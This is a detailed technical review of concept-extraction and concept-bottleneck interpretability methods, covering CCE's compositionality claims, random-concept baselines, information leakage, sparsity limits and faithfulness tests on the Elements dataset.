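Clustering fails differently. It tends to find whole combinations rather than single concepts, because red cubes resemble each other more than they resemble red spheres. In the same draft, its best match for "red cube" had a cosine similarity of 1.000, but its best match for "red" reached only 0.598. CCE matched "red" better (0.982) than "red cube" (0.847).

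CCE makes concepts from different attributes orthogonal by construction, because step 5 removes each attribute's subspace from the data before CCE clusters it for the next attribute. Their orthogonality is therefore not evidence that the model itself represents attributes orthogonally. Imposing it can be harmful if the model's own directions are not orthogonal or if attributes occur together.

In the earlier example, CCE's result depends on the order of its passes. Three quarters of the red objects were spheres, so the vector for "red" was (3, 2, 0). If CCE finds and removes this direction first, the only direction left for colour and shape is (−2, 3, 0), which it must use for "sphere". A blue sphere at (−3, 4, 0) then scores 1.00 for "sphere", but a red sphere at (3, 4, 0) scores only 0.33. If CCE had found shape first, it could have removed (0, 1, 0) and recovered both attributes correctly.

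*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method without this order. It learns a rotation of the whole space and divides the rotated space into blocks, choosing the rotation so that embeddings lie close to their nearest neighbours within each block. This method also makes the blocks orthogonal, but the paper presents orthogonality as a condition, asking how to find the subspaces "if orthogonal structure exists".

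Evidence for this structure has to come from methods that do not impose it. Uselis and colleagues compared the directions of labelled concepts in the original embedding space. Directions from different attributes were consistently less similar than directions from the same attribute. Because the directions were centred first, the informative result is the low similarity between attributes. This supports CCE's assumption as an approximation for the vision models they tested.

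### Recovering the mean embeddings

Stein and colleagues checked whether CCE finds the right concepts by comparing its vectors with the mean embeddings of the labelled groups. The average cosine similarity was 0.992 on CLEVR, 0.770 on CUB-sub and 0.804 on Truth-sub. The best of the other methods reached 0.745, 0.719 and 0.686, and random vectors stayed below 0.06.

Without labels, CCE sorted the CLEVR pictures almost perfectly by colour and by shape, which is an impressive clustering result. But the test is closely related to what CCE optimises. The second term in its objective pulls each concept vector towards the mean embedding of its cluster. If the first pass puts exactly the red objects in one cluster, that mean is by definition the ground-truth vector for "red". A high cosine similarity to that vector therefore shows that the clusters match the labels, but adds little evidence that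 the model itself uses those vectors.

The user's choice of how many concepts to extract also helped. For CLEVR, Stein and colleagues asked for three concepts per attribute, which is the true number of colours and of shapes. For Truth-sub, they asked for four concepts in one pass, two in another and three in a third. The last two numbers match the two truth values and the three topics. Someone with a new, unlabelled dataset would not know how many to ask for.

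The reported results on Truth-sub are inconsistent. In the appendix's breakdown by concept, CCE's cosine similarities are 0.90 for "truth", 0.94 for "animal", 0.85 for "company" and 0.64 for "invention", an average of 0.83. Dictionary learning averages 0.89 in the same breakdown, but the main table puts it well behind CCE. In the earlier draft from DebugML, CCE scored at least 0.995 on each of the three topics but only 0.514 on "truth". These experiments therefore leave it uncertain whether CCE can find a language model's direction for truth, which is probably the most interesting concept in the dataset.

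Rare concepts are harder to find. When Stein and colleagues removed a growing share of the red objects from CLEVR, the vector that CCE found for "red" moved further from the true one. The Silhouette score that CCE optimizes is an average over all points, so keeping a small group separate does little to improve it. Natural datasets contain many rare concepts, which may partly explain why recovery was worse outside CLEVR.

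For larger datasets without ground truth, Stein and colleagues looked at the images that scored highest for each concept. On bird photographs, CCE found a concept they named "Birds in Hands", which nobody had labelled, and adding it to "White Birds" retrieved images of white birds in hands. They also had GPT-4o name each concept from its top twenty images. On ImageNet, "Dogs" plus "Sleeping in various environments" gave "Sleeping Dogs". But "Waterfront Structures and Transportation" plus "Outdoor Activities and Wildlife" gave "British Heritage and Infrastructure", which is hard to see as a combination of the two.

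### The classification experiment

Stein and colleagues measured the accuracy gains on four full datasets: 11,788 photographs of birds (CUB), 10,015 images of skin lesions (HAM), 4,127 factual statements (Truth) and 18,846 newsgroup postings (News). The embeddings again came from CLIP and Llama-2 13B Chat. For each extraction method, they trained a linear classifier on the concept scores, following the procedure of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and repeated this with different numbers of concepts.

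The table gives the accuracy in per cent at the largest number of concepts.

| Method | CUB (100 concepts) | Truth (120) | HAM (500) | News (450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 76.49 | 87.89 | 80.05 | 61.67 |
| Matrix factorisation | 75.81 | 87.36 | 76.30 | 62.22 |
| Dictionary learning | 75.33 | 87.50 | 79.65 | 61.02 |
| Clustering | 74.99 | 87.16 | 78.67 | 57.02 |
| Principal components | 72.71 | 87.14 | 77.42 | 62.03 |
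| Concept Transformer | 65.60 | 84.52 | 72.71 | 47.21 |

CCE comes first on three datasets, by narrow margins of 0.68 percentage points on CUB, 0.39 on Truth and 0.40 on HAM. On News it comes third, behind matrix factorisation and principal components. This contradicts Stein and colleagues' claim that, with enough concepts, CCE outperforms all the unsupervised methods on every dataset. Still, CCE is the only method in the top three on all four. Matrix factorisation, for example, comes first on News and second on CUB, but second to last on HAM.

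It is hard to tell how much of this is noise. On CUB, the standard deviation of CCE's accuracy between runs is 0.47 points, not much less than its lead. For Truth, the paper reports an accuracy of 87.888% with a standard deviation of 0.001. That standard deviation cannot be in percentage points unless there were hundreds of runs, because changing the answer to one of the 4,127 statements moves the accuracy by 0.024 points. It is probably a proportion, which would make it 0.1 points. If so, the standard deviations on Truth and News are between about 0.1 and 0.3 points for the leading methods, and CCE's lead on Truth and its deficit on News are both only a little larger than the noise.

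CCE did poorly on all four datasets when it used few concepts. Stein and colleagues do not explain why, but the algorithm's design may be the reason. Its first twenty concepts on CUB all describe a single attribute, which is not enough to separate 200 species of bird, however detailed the description. The first twenty principal components, by contrast, cover the twenty directions in which the photographs vary most. If compositional concepts were better building blocks in general, one might have hoped for an advantage with few concepts, when the explanation is easiest to read.

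### Whether compositionality explains the gain

CCE produces the best compositionality scores and, on three datasets, the best accuracy, but its compositionality may not be the reason for its accuracy. A better test is whether methods with more compositional concepts generally classify better.

Stein and colleagues do not report this, but their tables allow a rough calculation. Rank the six methods by compositionality and by accuracy, and let d be the difference between a method's two ranks. Spearman's rank correlation for n methods is

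ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the result for three measures: the compositionality score, the precision with which base concepts predict combined ones, and the cosine similarity with the mean embeddings. The "four baselines" leave out CCE and the Concept Transformer.

| Measure compared with accuracy | CUB, six methods | CUB, four baselines | Truth, six methods | Truth, four baselines |
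|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality score | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Precision on combined concepts | −0.09 | −1.00 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Cosine with mean embeddings | 0.83 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Truth, more compositional methods tend to classify better. On CUB, the positive correlation between compositionality score and accuracy depends on CCE ranking first and the Concept Transformer last on both measures. Among the four baselines, principal components have the best compositionality score and the worst accuracy. If compositionality is measured by precision instead, the four baselines on CUB rank in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

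With only four methods, a correlation of 0.8 or more arises by chance one time in six. The rankings also come from different experiments. Compositionality could be measured only on the labelled subsets (261 of the 11,788 bird photographs and 1,125 of the 4,127 statements). Each method extracted new vectors for the full datasets, so compositionality was not measured for the vectors that produced the accuracy figures.

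Cosine similarity with the mean embeddings follows accuracy more closely than the other measures do. This is some evidence that finding the labelled groups helps classification, but it could help even if the groups' vectors did not add up. A group's mean, after subtracting the overall average, points from the rest of the data towards that group, so it is a useful direction for a linear classifier.

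CCE's search for clusters could produce its gain in the same way. CCE finds subspaces in which the data fall into groups, whereas principal component analysis finds directions in which the data vary, whether or not the variation separates anything. Subspaces that group the data are likely to help separate species or diagnoses, which would improve accuracy even if "small" and "white" did not combine into "small white".

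One could test this by running CCE without step 5, which imposes orthogonality between attributes, and measuring accuracy. The published ablations change the clustering loss and the matching term instead, and they report compositionality, precision and cosine similarity but not downstream accuracy. No independent group appears to have repeated the classification experiments in 2025 or 2026.

Results for three of the baseline methods in another setting suggest caution about small differences in accuracy. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) extracted 20 concepts per class from an image classifier that represents each kind of object as a three-dimensional volume. Accuracy was 99.39% with principal components, 99.36% with clustering and 99.25% with matrix factorisation. On FDD, the paper's measure of faithfulness (lower is better), clustering scored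 0.32, principal components 0.39 and matrix factorisation 0.83. Principal components had the highest accuracy but not the best FDD, and matrix factorisation was only 0.14 points less accurate than principal components but had more than twice the FDD. Accuracies this close to 100% leave little room for differences, so they could not have shown how poorly matrix factorisation did on FDD.

### How concept scores can beat the embeddings they come from

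Stein and colleagues report that CCE's concept scores beat the "No concept" baseline, a linear classifier on the raw embeddings, by a large margin on CUB and HAM. They suggest that the concepts might be more relevant to the tasks than the raw embeddings.

The result is surprising because the scores contain nothing that is not in the embedding. Let ẑ be an embedding divided by its length, and let V be the matrix whose rows are the concept vectors, each divided by its length. The cosine scores are then s = Vẑ. A linear classifier with coefficients W and intercepts b computes

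Ws + b = W(Vẑ) + b = (WV)ẑ + b

which is also a linear classifier on ẑ, with coefficients WV. Whatever a linear classifier can do with the concept scores, another one can do with the normalised embeddings. The reverse is not true when there are fewer concepts than dimensions. CLIP embeddings have between 512 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the version, so 100 concept scores discard most of the directions.

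The advantage must therefore come from how the classifiers were trained or from the division by length.

Normalisation could matter because it changes which rules a linear classifier can express. The rule "cosine similarity with red above 0.5" selects a cone of embeddings around the red direction, and no linear rule on the raw embeddings selects the same set. If embedding length varies for reasons unrelated to the class, removing it may also help the classifier. The paper does not specify whether the "No concept" classifier received normalised embeddings.

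Using fewer inputs can also reduce overfitting. To distinguish 200 species, a linear classifier needs 20,200 coefficients, including intercepts, if its inputs are 100 concept scores, and 102,600 if its input is a 512-number embedding. CUB has only about 59 photographs per species, including the test set, so the larger classifier can more easily fit chance patterns in the training set. In that case, discarding directions in the embedding may improve accuracy on new photographs, even if the model relies on them.

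The penalty on the coefficients is another possible explanation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the elastic net, which adds a constant times α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw² to the training loss. Suppose the vector for "red" has length 1 and 512 entries of equal size. A rule that uses the score for "red" needs one coefficient of 1, while the same rule on the embedding needs 512 coefficients of about 0.044. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 for the score and 22.6 for the embedding. If both classifiers have the same penalty, it can therefore suppress a rule on the embedding that it would allow on the scores.

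Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who introduced the procedure, did not find this advantage. Concept scores were less accurate than the original model on all six image datasets they tested. On CUB, for instance, accuracy was 58.8% with concept scores and 61.2% with the original model. Their concepts came from people rather than from CCE, and their CUB baseline was a complete network trained on birds, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But they do show that concept scores have no general advantage over the representation they come from.

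A fairer baseline for CCE would use normalised embeddings and choose the penalty strength separately for each classifier. One could also rotate the embeddings at random before training. A rotation preserves all information and distances, so if it changed the baseline's accuracy by several points, the choice of coordinates would be affecting the result independently of any concepts.

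## Why meaningless concepts can classify as well as meaningful ones

Rotating the concept vectors is as harmless to a classifier as rotating the embeddings, but it can turn readable concepts into unreadable ones.

### Four objects on two sets of axes

Suppose a model represents four objects with two numbers each: a red cube at (1, 1), a red sphere at (1, −1), a blue cube at (−1, 1) and a blue sphere at (−1, −1). Concept set A is the two axes, (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "cube". Set B is the same axes turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The table gives each object's score on each concept, which here is their dot product.

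| Object | A, "red" | A, "cube" | B, first | B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red sphere | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Blue sphere | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

No ordinary word describes the vectors in B. The first gives red cubes a high score, blue spheres a low score and everything else zero. But a classifier that can use both concepts in a set does equally well with A or B. It can recover redness from B by adding the two scores and dividing by 1.41, so every linear rule on A has an exact equivalent on B. Both sets also reconstruct every embedding exactly.

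The two sets differ in accuracy when the classifier can use only one concept. If the question is "is it red?", A gives 100% accuracy and B gives 75%, because each vector in B gives a red object and a blue object the same score of zero. If the question is "is it a red cube?", B gives 100%, with a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.41, and A gives 75%, which is no better than always answering no.

The two cases use the same model and differ only in the question. Accuracy with few concepts therefore measures how well the concepts fit the task, not how well they fit the model. Reconstruction error does not show which set fits the model better either, because any single vector from either set leaves half of the embeddings' squared length unexplained.

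A penalty on the coefficients can favour concept scores over raw embeddings, but it can also favour one of two equivalent concept sets over the other. The absolute values of the coefficients in the rule for "red" sum to 1 with set A and 1.41 with set B, so a penalty on that sum favours set A.

### Rebuilding the embedding from random scores

Set B at least has some geometric relation to colour and shape, but Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even random vectors can suffice for classification. They assume that all embeddings lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, where m may be far smaller than d, the length of an embedding. Let U be a matrix whose m columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace. Every embedding is then a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers.

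Let P be a matrix of K random concept vectors, one per row, with entries from a normal distribution. The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where σ is a reversible function such as tanh, or no function at all. The model's own head is linear apart from a final softmax, which turns its results into probabilities, so its output is softmax(Wa). If K is at least m, a new classifier can reproduce this output from the random scores:

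1. Undo σ, which gives σ⁻¹(c) = Pa = PUz.
2. Write M for the product PU, which has K rows and m columns. Because P is random, the columns of M are linearly independent with probability 1, so MᵀM has an inverse.
3. Compute the pseudoinverse M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ. Since M⁺M is the identity, z = M⁺σ⁻¹(c).
4. Rebuild the embedding as a = UM⁺σ⁻¹(c).
5. Apply the head's own weights, which gives softmax(WUM⁺σ⁻¹(c)).

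For example, if every background in the three-number model from the beginning is black, the third number is always zero and m = 2. The red sphere at (3, 4, 0) then scores 11 and 5 on two arbitrary concept vectors, (1, 2, 5) and (3, −1, 2). A classifier can recover its redness as (11 + 2 × 5)/7 = 3 and its roundness as (3 × 11 − 5)/7 = 4. The same two formulas work for every other object.

Without σ, the classifier in step 5 is linear, as in most post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Cosine scores lose the embedding's length, but this does not change the most likely class if the head has no intercepts.

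The construction needs randomness only to make the columns of M independent. Meaningful concept vectors that are also independent allow the same construction, so a classifier may be using them to rebuild the embedding too, whatever their names. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that causes recent models of this kind to bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

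Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, had already proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. Take any linear rule on the embedding, with coefficients w, and approximate it as well as possible with a linear rule on K random scores. The expected squared error is at most

λ(1 − K/d)‖w‖² for K below d, and zero from K = d onwards,

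where λ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. With 512-number embeddings, 100 random concepts reduce the bound by only a fifth, and 256 reduce it by half. But the bound is pessimistic, because it treats every lost direction as if it varied as much as the widest one. If most of the variance lies in a few dozen directions, the actual error will be much smaller.

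### Curved sets of embeddings

Many researchers suspect that embeddings lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with few dimensions. Curvature makes it harder to recover an embedding from its concept scores. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but one score is not enough to locate a point on it, because points with the same score lie on a line at right angles to the concept vector, and that line can cross the circle twice.

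For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues turn to a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The original lemma concerns a finite set of points, and it guarantees that enough random projections nearly preserve all the distances between them. The version for manifolds, which Baraniuk and Wakin proved in 2009, covers every point on a smooth, compact surface. With probability 1 − p, random projections change no distance by more than a fraction ε, provided that K is of the order of

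m · log(dVR/(τε)) · log(1/p) / ε²

Here V is the surface's volume, 1/τ limits how sharply it bends, and R describes how efficiently small patches can cover it. The required number of concepts grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of d, the length of the embeddings. Doubling d while the surface stays the same therefore raises that number only slightly.

If the projections preserve distances, different embeddings have different scores, so the scores determine the embedding. This conclusion is weaker than in the flat case because the function that recovers the embedding may be nonlinear. The new classifier therefore has to be flexible enough to learn that function, as a network with several layers can be. The lemma does not guarantee that a linear classifier will succeed. It also gives no usable number for a particular model, since nobody knows V, R or τ for CLIP, and the formula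 omits a constant factor. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that the manifold assumption may fail in some settings.

### Random concepts on CIFAR-100

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether random concepts work in practice on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes, using embeddings from a frozen CLIP ResNet-50. They drew random concept vectors, scaled each to length one and froze them. They then trained only a linear classifier on the concept scores, with the usual penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients.

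For comparison, they built bottlenecks from three sources of meaningful concepts: Broden, a collection of images with concept labels; ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge; and GPT-3, which can list concepts for each class. They learned the vectors for some bottlenecks from Broden's labelled images, and for others they used vision-language models such as CLIP to label the concepts in each CIFAR-100 photograph.

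As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. In sets of equal size, meaningful concepts did only marginally better than random ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a set of generated images called Elements. They plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers.

They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embeddings from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added concepts. This supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that the classifier rebuilds the whole embedding, since it may need only the part that separates the classes.

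These results affect how to interpret accuracy figures for bottlenecks of different sizes. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their labelled concepts with a larger bank from text, some of the rise in CIFAR-100 accuracy may have come from having three times as many vectors. CCE's accuracy on CUB is also hard to interpret without knowing what 100 random vectors would achieve on the same embeddings. Its narrow lead could be real but small compared with the accuracy that all the methods get from the embedding.

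*Concepts from Representations* gives further evidence that accuracy depends on how much of the embedding the scores retain. It reports accuracy averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. Accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped improving at 300. The number of concepts required did not depend on the number of classes, which would be surprising if each class needed its own descriptive concepts. Choosing concepts to minimise the reconstruction error also gave higher accuracy than clustering the candidates or sampling them at random. All the candidates had names, so this comparison is between better and worse selections of meaningful concepts.

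### Information leakage

Researchers call it "information leakage" when a concept score carries information that isn't part of the concept. Suppose the score for "red" is 1.0 for red cubes, 0.9 for red spheres and 0 for anything blue. The score detects red perfectly, but a classifier can also use it to tell red cubes from red spheres, by checking whether it is above 0.95. Random concepts are the extreme case, because all the information in their scores is leakage.

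*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains the problem with two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a score to predict "red" pushes it towards being sufficient but does nothing to make it minimal. Concept scores can therefore be highly accurate and still have severe leakage.

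One proposed remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before classification. This works in the example, where red cubes and red spheres both become 1. It works less well with many concepts, because the whole set of scores retains a great deal of information even though rounding removes most of it from each score. By a standard result about random vectors, if two embeddings are at an angle of θ degrees, a random concept gives them scores with opposite signs with probability θ/180. Counting the disagreements among 1,000 rounded scores therefore gives an estimate of the angle with a standard error of less than three degrees.

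*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes several ways a classifier can get information beyond the concepts themselves. Task leakage occurs when the model's score for a concept, Ĉ, carries more information about the class, Y, than the concept's true value, C, does, so that I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, as "red" did about shape. Some models, such as the hybrid of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, give the classifier direct access to the input or the embedding alongside the concepts.

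Several measures of leakage appeared in 2025 and 2026. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes one called LEAK, which compares how well the learned concept scores and the concepts' true values predict the class. The comparison starts with the concept whose true values correlate least strongly with the class, and is repeated as the other concepts are added one at a time, in order of increasing correlation. LEAK averages the learned scores' advantage across these comparisons, counting it as zero wherever they have none, and scales the result. A value of 0 means the learned scores never predict better than the true values, and a value near 1 means they leak a lot of information about the class. The order matters because concepts irrelevant to the class should not help to predict it.

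In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the additional information directly by training a classifier. Their results were more stable with some classifiers than with others. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two measures of leakage to four kinds of bottleneck model. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a concept's score gives about the class than the concept's true value does, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two concepts' scores give about each other, averaged over pairs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a concept-task leakage of 0.052 and an interconcept leakage of 0.012. A probabilistic version had the most leakage, with 0.108 and 0.041. ECBM, an energy-based version,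 had almost none, with 0.002 and 0.000, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Low leakage therefore does not guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction. The figures come from a single training run per model.

All these measures need the true values of the concepts, which may not exist for a cluster centre that somebody named afterwards. Leakage is also a different failing from a wrong name. Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained concept scores with no errors in one of their tests on Elements, but the classifier still used leaked information.

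### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues accept that random concepts can reach high accuracy, but they have a good reply. Random concepts succeed by combining a great many scores, so accuracy should become informative again if the classifier may use only a few. They define the number of effective concepts, NEC, as the average number of concepts with a nonzero coefficient per class. With C classes, K concepts and coefficients W, it is

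NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and the bracket counts 1 for each nonzero coefficient. To reach a chosen NEC, they adjust the penalty on the coefficients and then delete the smallest ones that remain. They recommend an NEC of 5, since a person can check five concepts without much effort.

Their own method, VLG-CBM, uses a language model to generate concepts that describe each class. It then uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to check the training images for these concepts, and the detections serve as labels for learning the concept scores. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5. The other three methods also take their concepts from language models, and two of them work only with CLIP.

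| Concepts | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | CUB, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 | 68.91 | 41.49 |
| LM4CV | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 | – | – |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 | – | – |
| LF-CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 | 53.51 | 60.30 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 | 75.79 | 73.15 |

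The CIFAR-100 column supports the reply. Schmalwasser and colleagues found hardly any difference between random and meaningful concepts on the same dataset and type of network when they set no limit. With a limit of five, VLG-CBM is 36 points ahead of the random vectors.

The limit also makes short explanations more complete. People often explain a prediction by listing the five concepts that contributed most, even if the classifier used hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest coefficients for each class. This changed 49% of predictions for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, but only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit. A short explanation of VLG-CBM is therefore almost complete, but it explains the new bottleneck model, not the network that supplied the embeddings.

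The results for CUB are less favourable to the reply. Random vectors reach 25% accuracy with embeddings from CLIP, but the same number reaches 69% with embeddings from a ResNet-18 network trained on these birds. That is higher than LF-CBM's 54% and only seven points below VLG-CBM. This is probably because a network trained to tell the 200 species apart already groups the photographs of each species tightly, so scores along almost any few directions are enough to distinguish many of them. Without the random-concept control, 69% accuracy with five concepts per class could be mistaken for evidence of good concepts.

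LM4CV does worse than random for a different reason. Its classifier uses every concept for every class, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with only five concepts for all 200 species. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether its individual concept vectors are any good.

### Disguised classes and hidden contributions

Limiting the number of concepts per prediction also fails if the concept vectors actually encode classes. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in VLG-CBM. They replaced its concepts for CUB with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and otherwise followed the original procedure. Accuracy came close to that of the unrestricted network even when each prediction used only one or two concepts.

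Meaningless concepts can classify well because of how VLG-CBM labels images. It checks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If "bird pizza" is assigned to a single species, all its positive examples are photographs of that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species. When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and meaningless concepts. Real concepts then performed only slightly better than meaningless ones when few concepts contributed.

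Set B in the worked example has the same advantage. Its first concept is enough to identify the red cube because that concept's vector points from the other objects towards the red cube. Renaming the concept "bird pizza" would not change how well it classifies.

De Santis and colleagues also count concepts differently. An NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in a task with three classes, which may be too few if a class is varied. ImageNet's pineapples, for instance, may be peeled or growing in a field. The researchers' measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), therefore counts concepts separately for each image. It multiplies each concept's score by its coefficient, ignores the sign, and finds the smallest number of concepts that make up a chosen share of the total, usually 95%. NCC is the average of this number over all images and classes.

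In the worked example, this change removes the difference between the two sets. To answer "is it red?" with B, the classifier adds the two scores. For each object, one of the scores is zero, so only one concept contributes, and B now gets 100% at an NCC of 1. To answer "is it a red cube?" with A, the classifier can give "red" a coefficient of 1 and "cube" a coefficient of 0.05, with an intercept of −1. Only the red cube then gets a positive result, 0.05, so A also gets 100%. "Red" makes up 95.2% of the contributions, so the NCC is 1, although "cube" is what distinguishes the red cube from the red sphere. Training may rarely produce such unequal coefficients, but the 5% that NCC leaves out can determine the answer.

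### Concepts taken from the model itself

The most promising use of a limit is to test concepts that come from the model. De Santis and colleagues extracted directions from trained networks with a sparse autoencoder, then had GPT-4.1 name them and label about 1,000 images for each. They trained new concept scores on those labels. On CUB, at an NCC of 5, this method reached 73.70% accuracy, compared with 69.12% for VLG-CBM with the corrected labelling, 58.08% for LF-CBM and 76.67% for the original network. On ImageNet, it reached 72.18%, LF-CBM 62.20% and the original network 76.15%.

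De Santis and colleagues had expected concepts that originate in the network to predict better, and these results fit. But when ten or more concepts contributed, the advantage on CUB disappeared and meaningless words did about as well. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

The concepts were also tested on the same classifications that the networks had been trained for. The directions a network uses are then likely to be much the same as those that separate the classes, so the test cannot show whether the concepts fit the model or only the task. In the worked example, a network trained to recognise red cubes might well rely on the first vector of B, in which case B should score higher. But if the network represents colour and shape separately and its concepts are tested on red cubes, B still scores higher when only one concept is allowed,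 so the limit favours the wrong set. For the same reason, CCE's poor accuracy with few concepts does not show that its concepts misdescribe CLIP.

Even when the task is the one the network was trained for, accuracy measures how often the concept model gives the correct answer, not how often it gives the same answer as the network. The original network classifies 76.67% of the bird photographs correctly, and the concept model classifies 73.70% correctly. With those accuracies, the two models could agree on anywhere from 50% to 97% of the photographs.

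## Whether concept scores match the concepts they are named after

Schmalwasser and colleagues, who judge concept scores by the true concept labels rather than by downstream accuracy, give their definition of faithfulness a precise form. A concept projection π is faithful if it minimises

E[L(π(f(x)), c)]

where f(x) is the embedding of an input x, c is the list of its true concept labels, and L measures the error, for example by the squared difference. The average runs over inputs from the task itself. A score for "striped" that works on photographs of fabric but fails on zebras is therefore unfaithful if the task is to classify animals. The definition is lenient in another respect, because it asks only for the smallest achievable error. If the embeddings contain no trace of texture, the best possible score for "striped" is faithful but useless.

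### A fixed rule in place of a trained classifier

Few datasets come with complete concept labels, so *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced an artificial one called Elements. The experimenter controls the colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position of the simple objects in its images. The experimenter also defines the classes, and so knows exactly how they depend on the concepts.

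Schmalwasser and colleagues used 36 classes, such as "red striped square", so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.03. They trained a network on images with several objects, froze it, and then applied it to a new task with one object per image.

They then classified the images with both the usual classifier, trained on the concept scores, and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. If somebody swaps the vectors for "red" and "blue", the trained classifier learns that a high score for "blue" means a red object, and it loses no accuracy. The fixed rule still treats a high score for "blue" as a blue object, so it gets every red and every blue object wrong.

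The table shows the results for different sources of concept vectors. In the first four rows, the concept labels were correct but the images varied. In the last four, the images came from the task but the labels contained errors.

| Source of the concept vectors | Concept accuracy on the task | Cosine with "true" direction | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
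| Several objects, all showing the concept | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one showing it | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25% random label errors | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

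The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row. With the fixed rule, accuracy falls to 0.21 for concepts learned from visually different images, such as abstract patterns, and to 0.04 for labels from the object detector Grounding DINO.

Concept accuracy can also mislead. Each object has one shape, one colour and one texture, so if there are ten concepts (four shapes, three colours and three textures would make 36 classes), answering "no" to every concept is right 70% of the time. The scores trained on labels from CLIP and DINOv3 do worse than that, yet the fixed rule classifies more than half of the images correctly with them. In the second row, concept accuracy is only 0.70, but the fixed rule's accuracy is 0.99. The rule must be using the size of the scores rather than yes-or-no answers, and the right concepts must score highest even though scores fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

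Concept accuracy can also be high when fixed-rule accuracy is low. If the scores are right for every shape and colour but always indicate the wrong texture, two in ten are wrong, so concept accuracy is 80%, but the fixed rule is never right. Errors concentrated in this way could explain why Grounding DINO's labels led to a concept accuracy of 0.85 but a fixed-rule accuracy of 0.04.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* avoids choosing a cut-off by using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so it doesn't depend on how rare the concept is.

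### When the concept images differ from the task

To explain the failure with visually different images, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models trained on one kind of data and applied to another:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

Here J_task is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the task, and J_aux is their error on the auxiliary images used to learn the concepts. The divergence d measures how different the two sets of embeddings are. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single projection can achieve on both datasets.

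They estimate the divergence by training a second classifier, called a discriminator:

1. Pool the embeddings of the auxiliary images and the task images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell which dataset each embedding comes from.
3. Measure its error rate ε on embeddings it has not seen.
4. Set d = 2(1 − 2ε).

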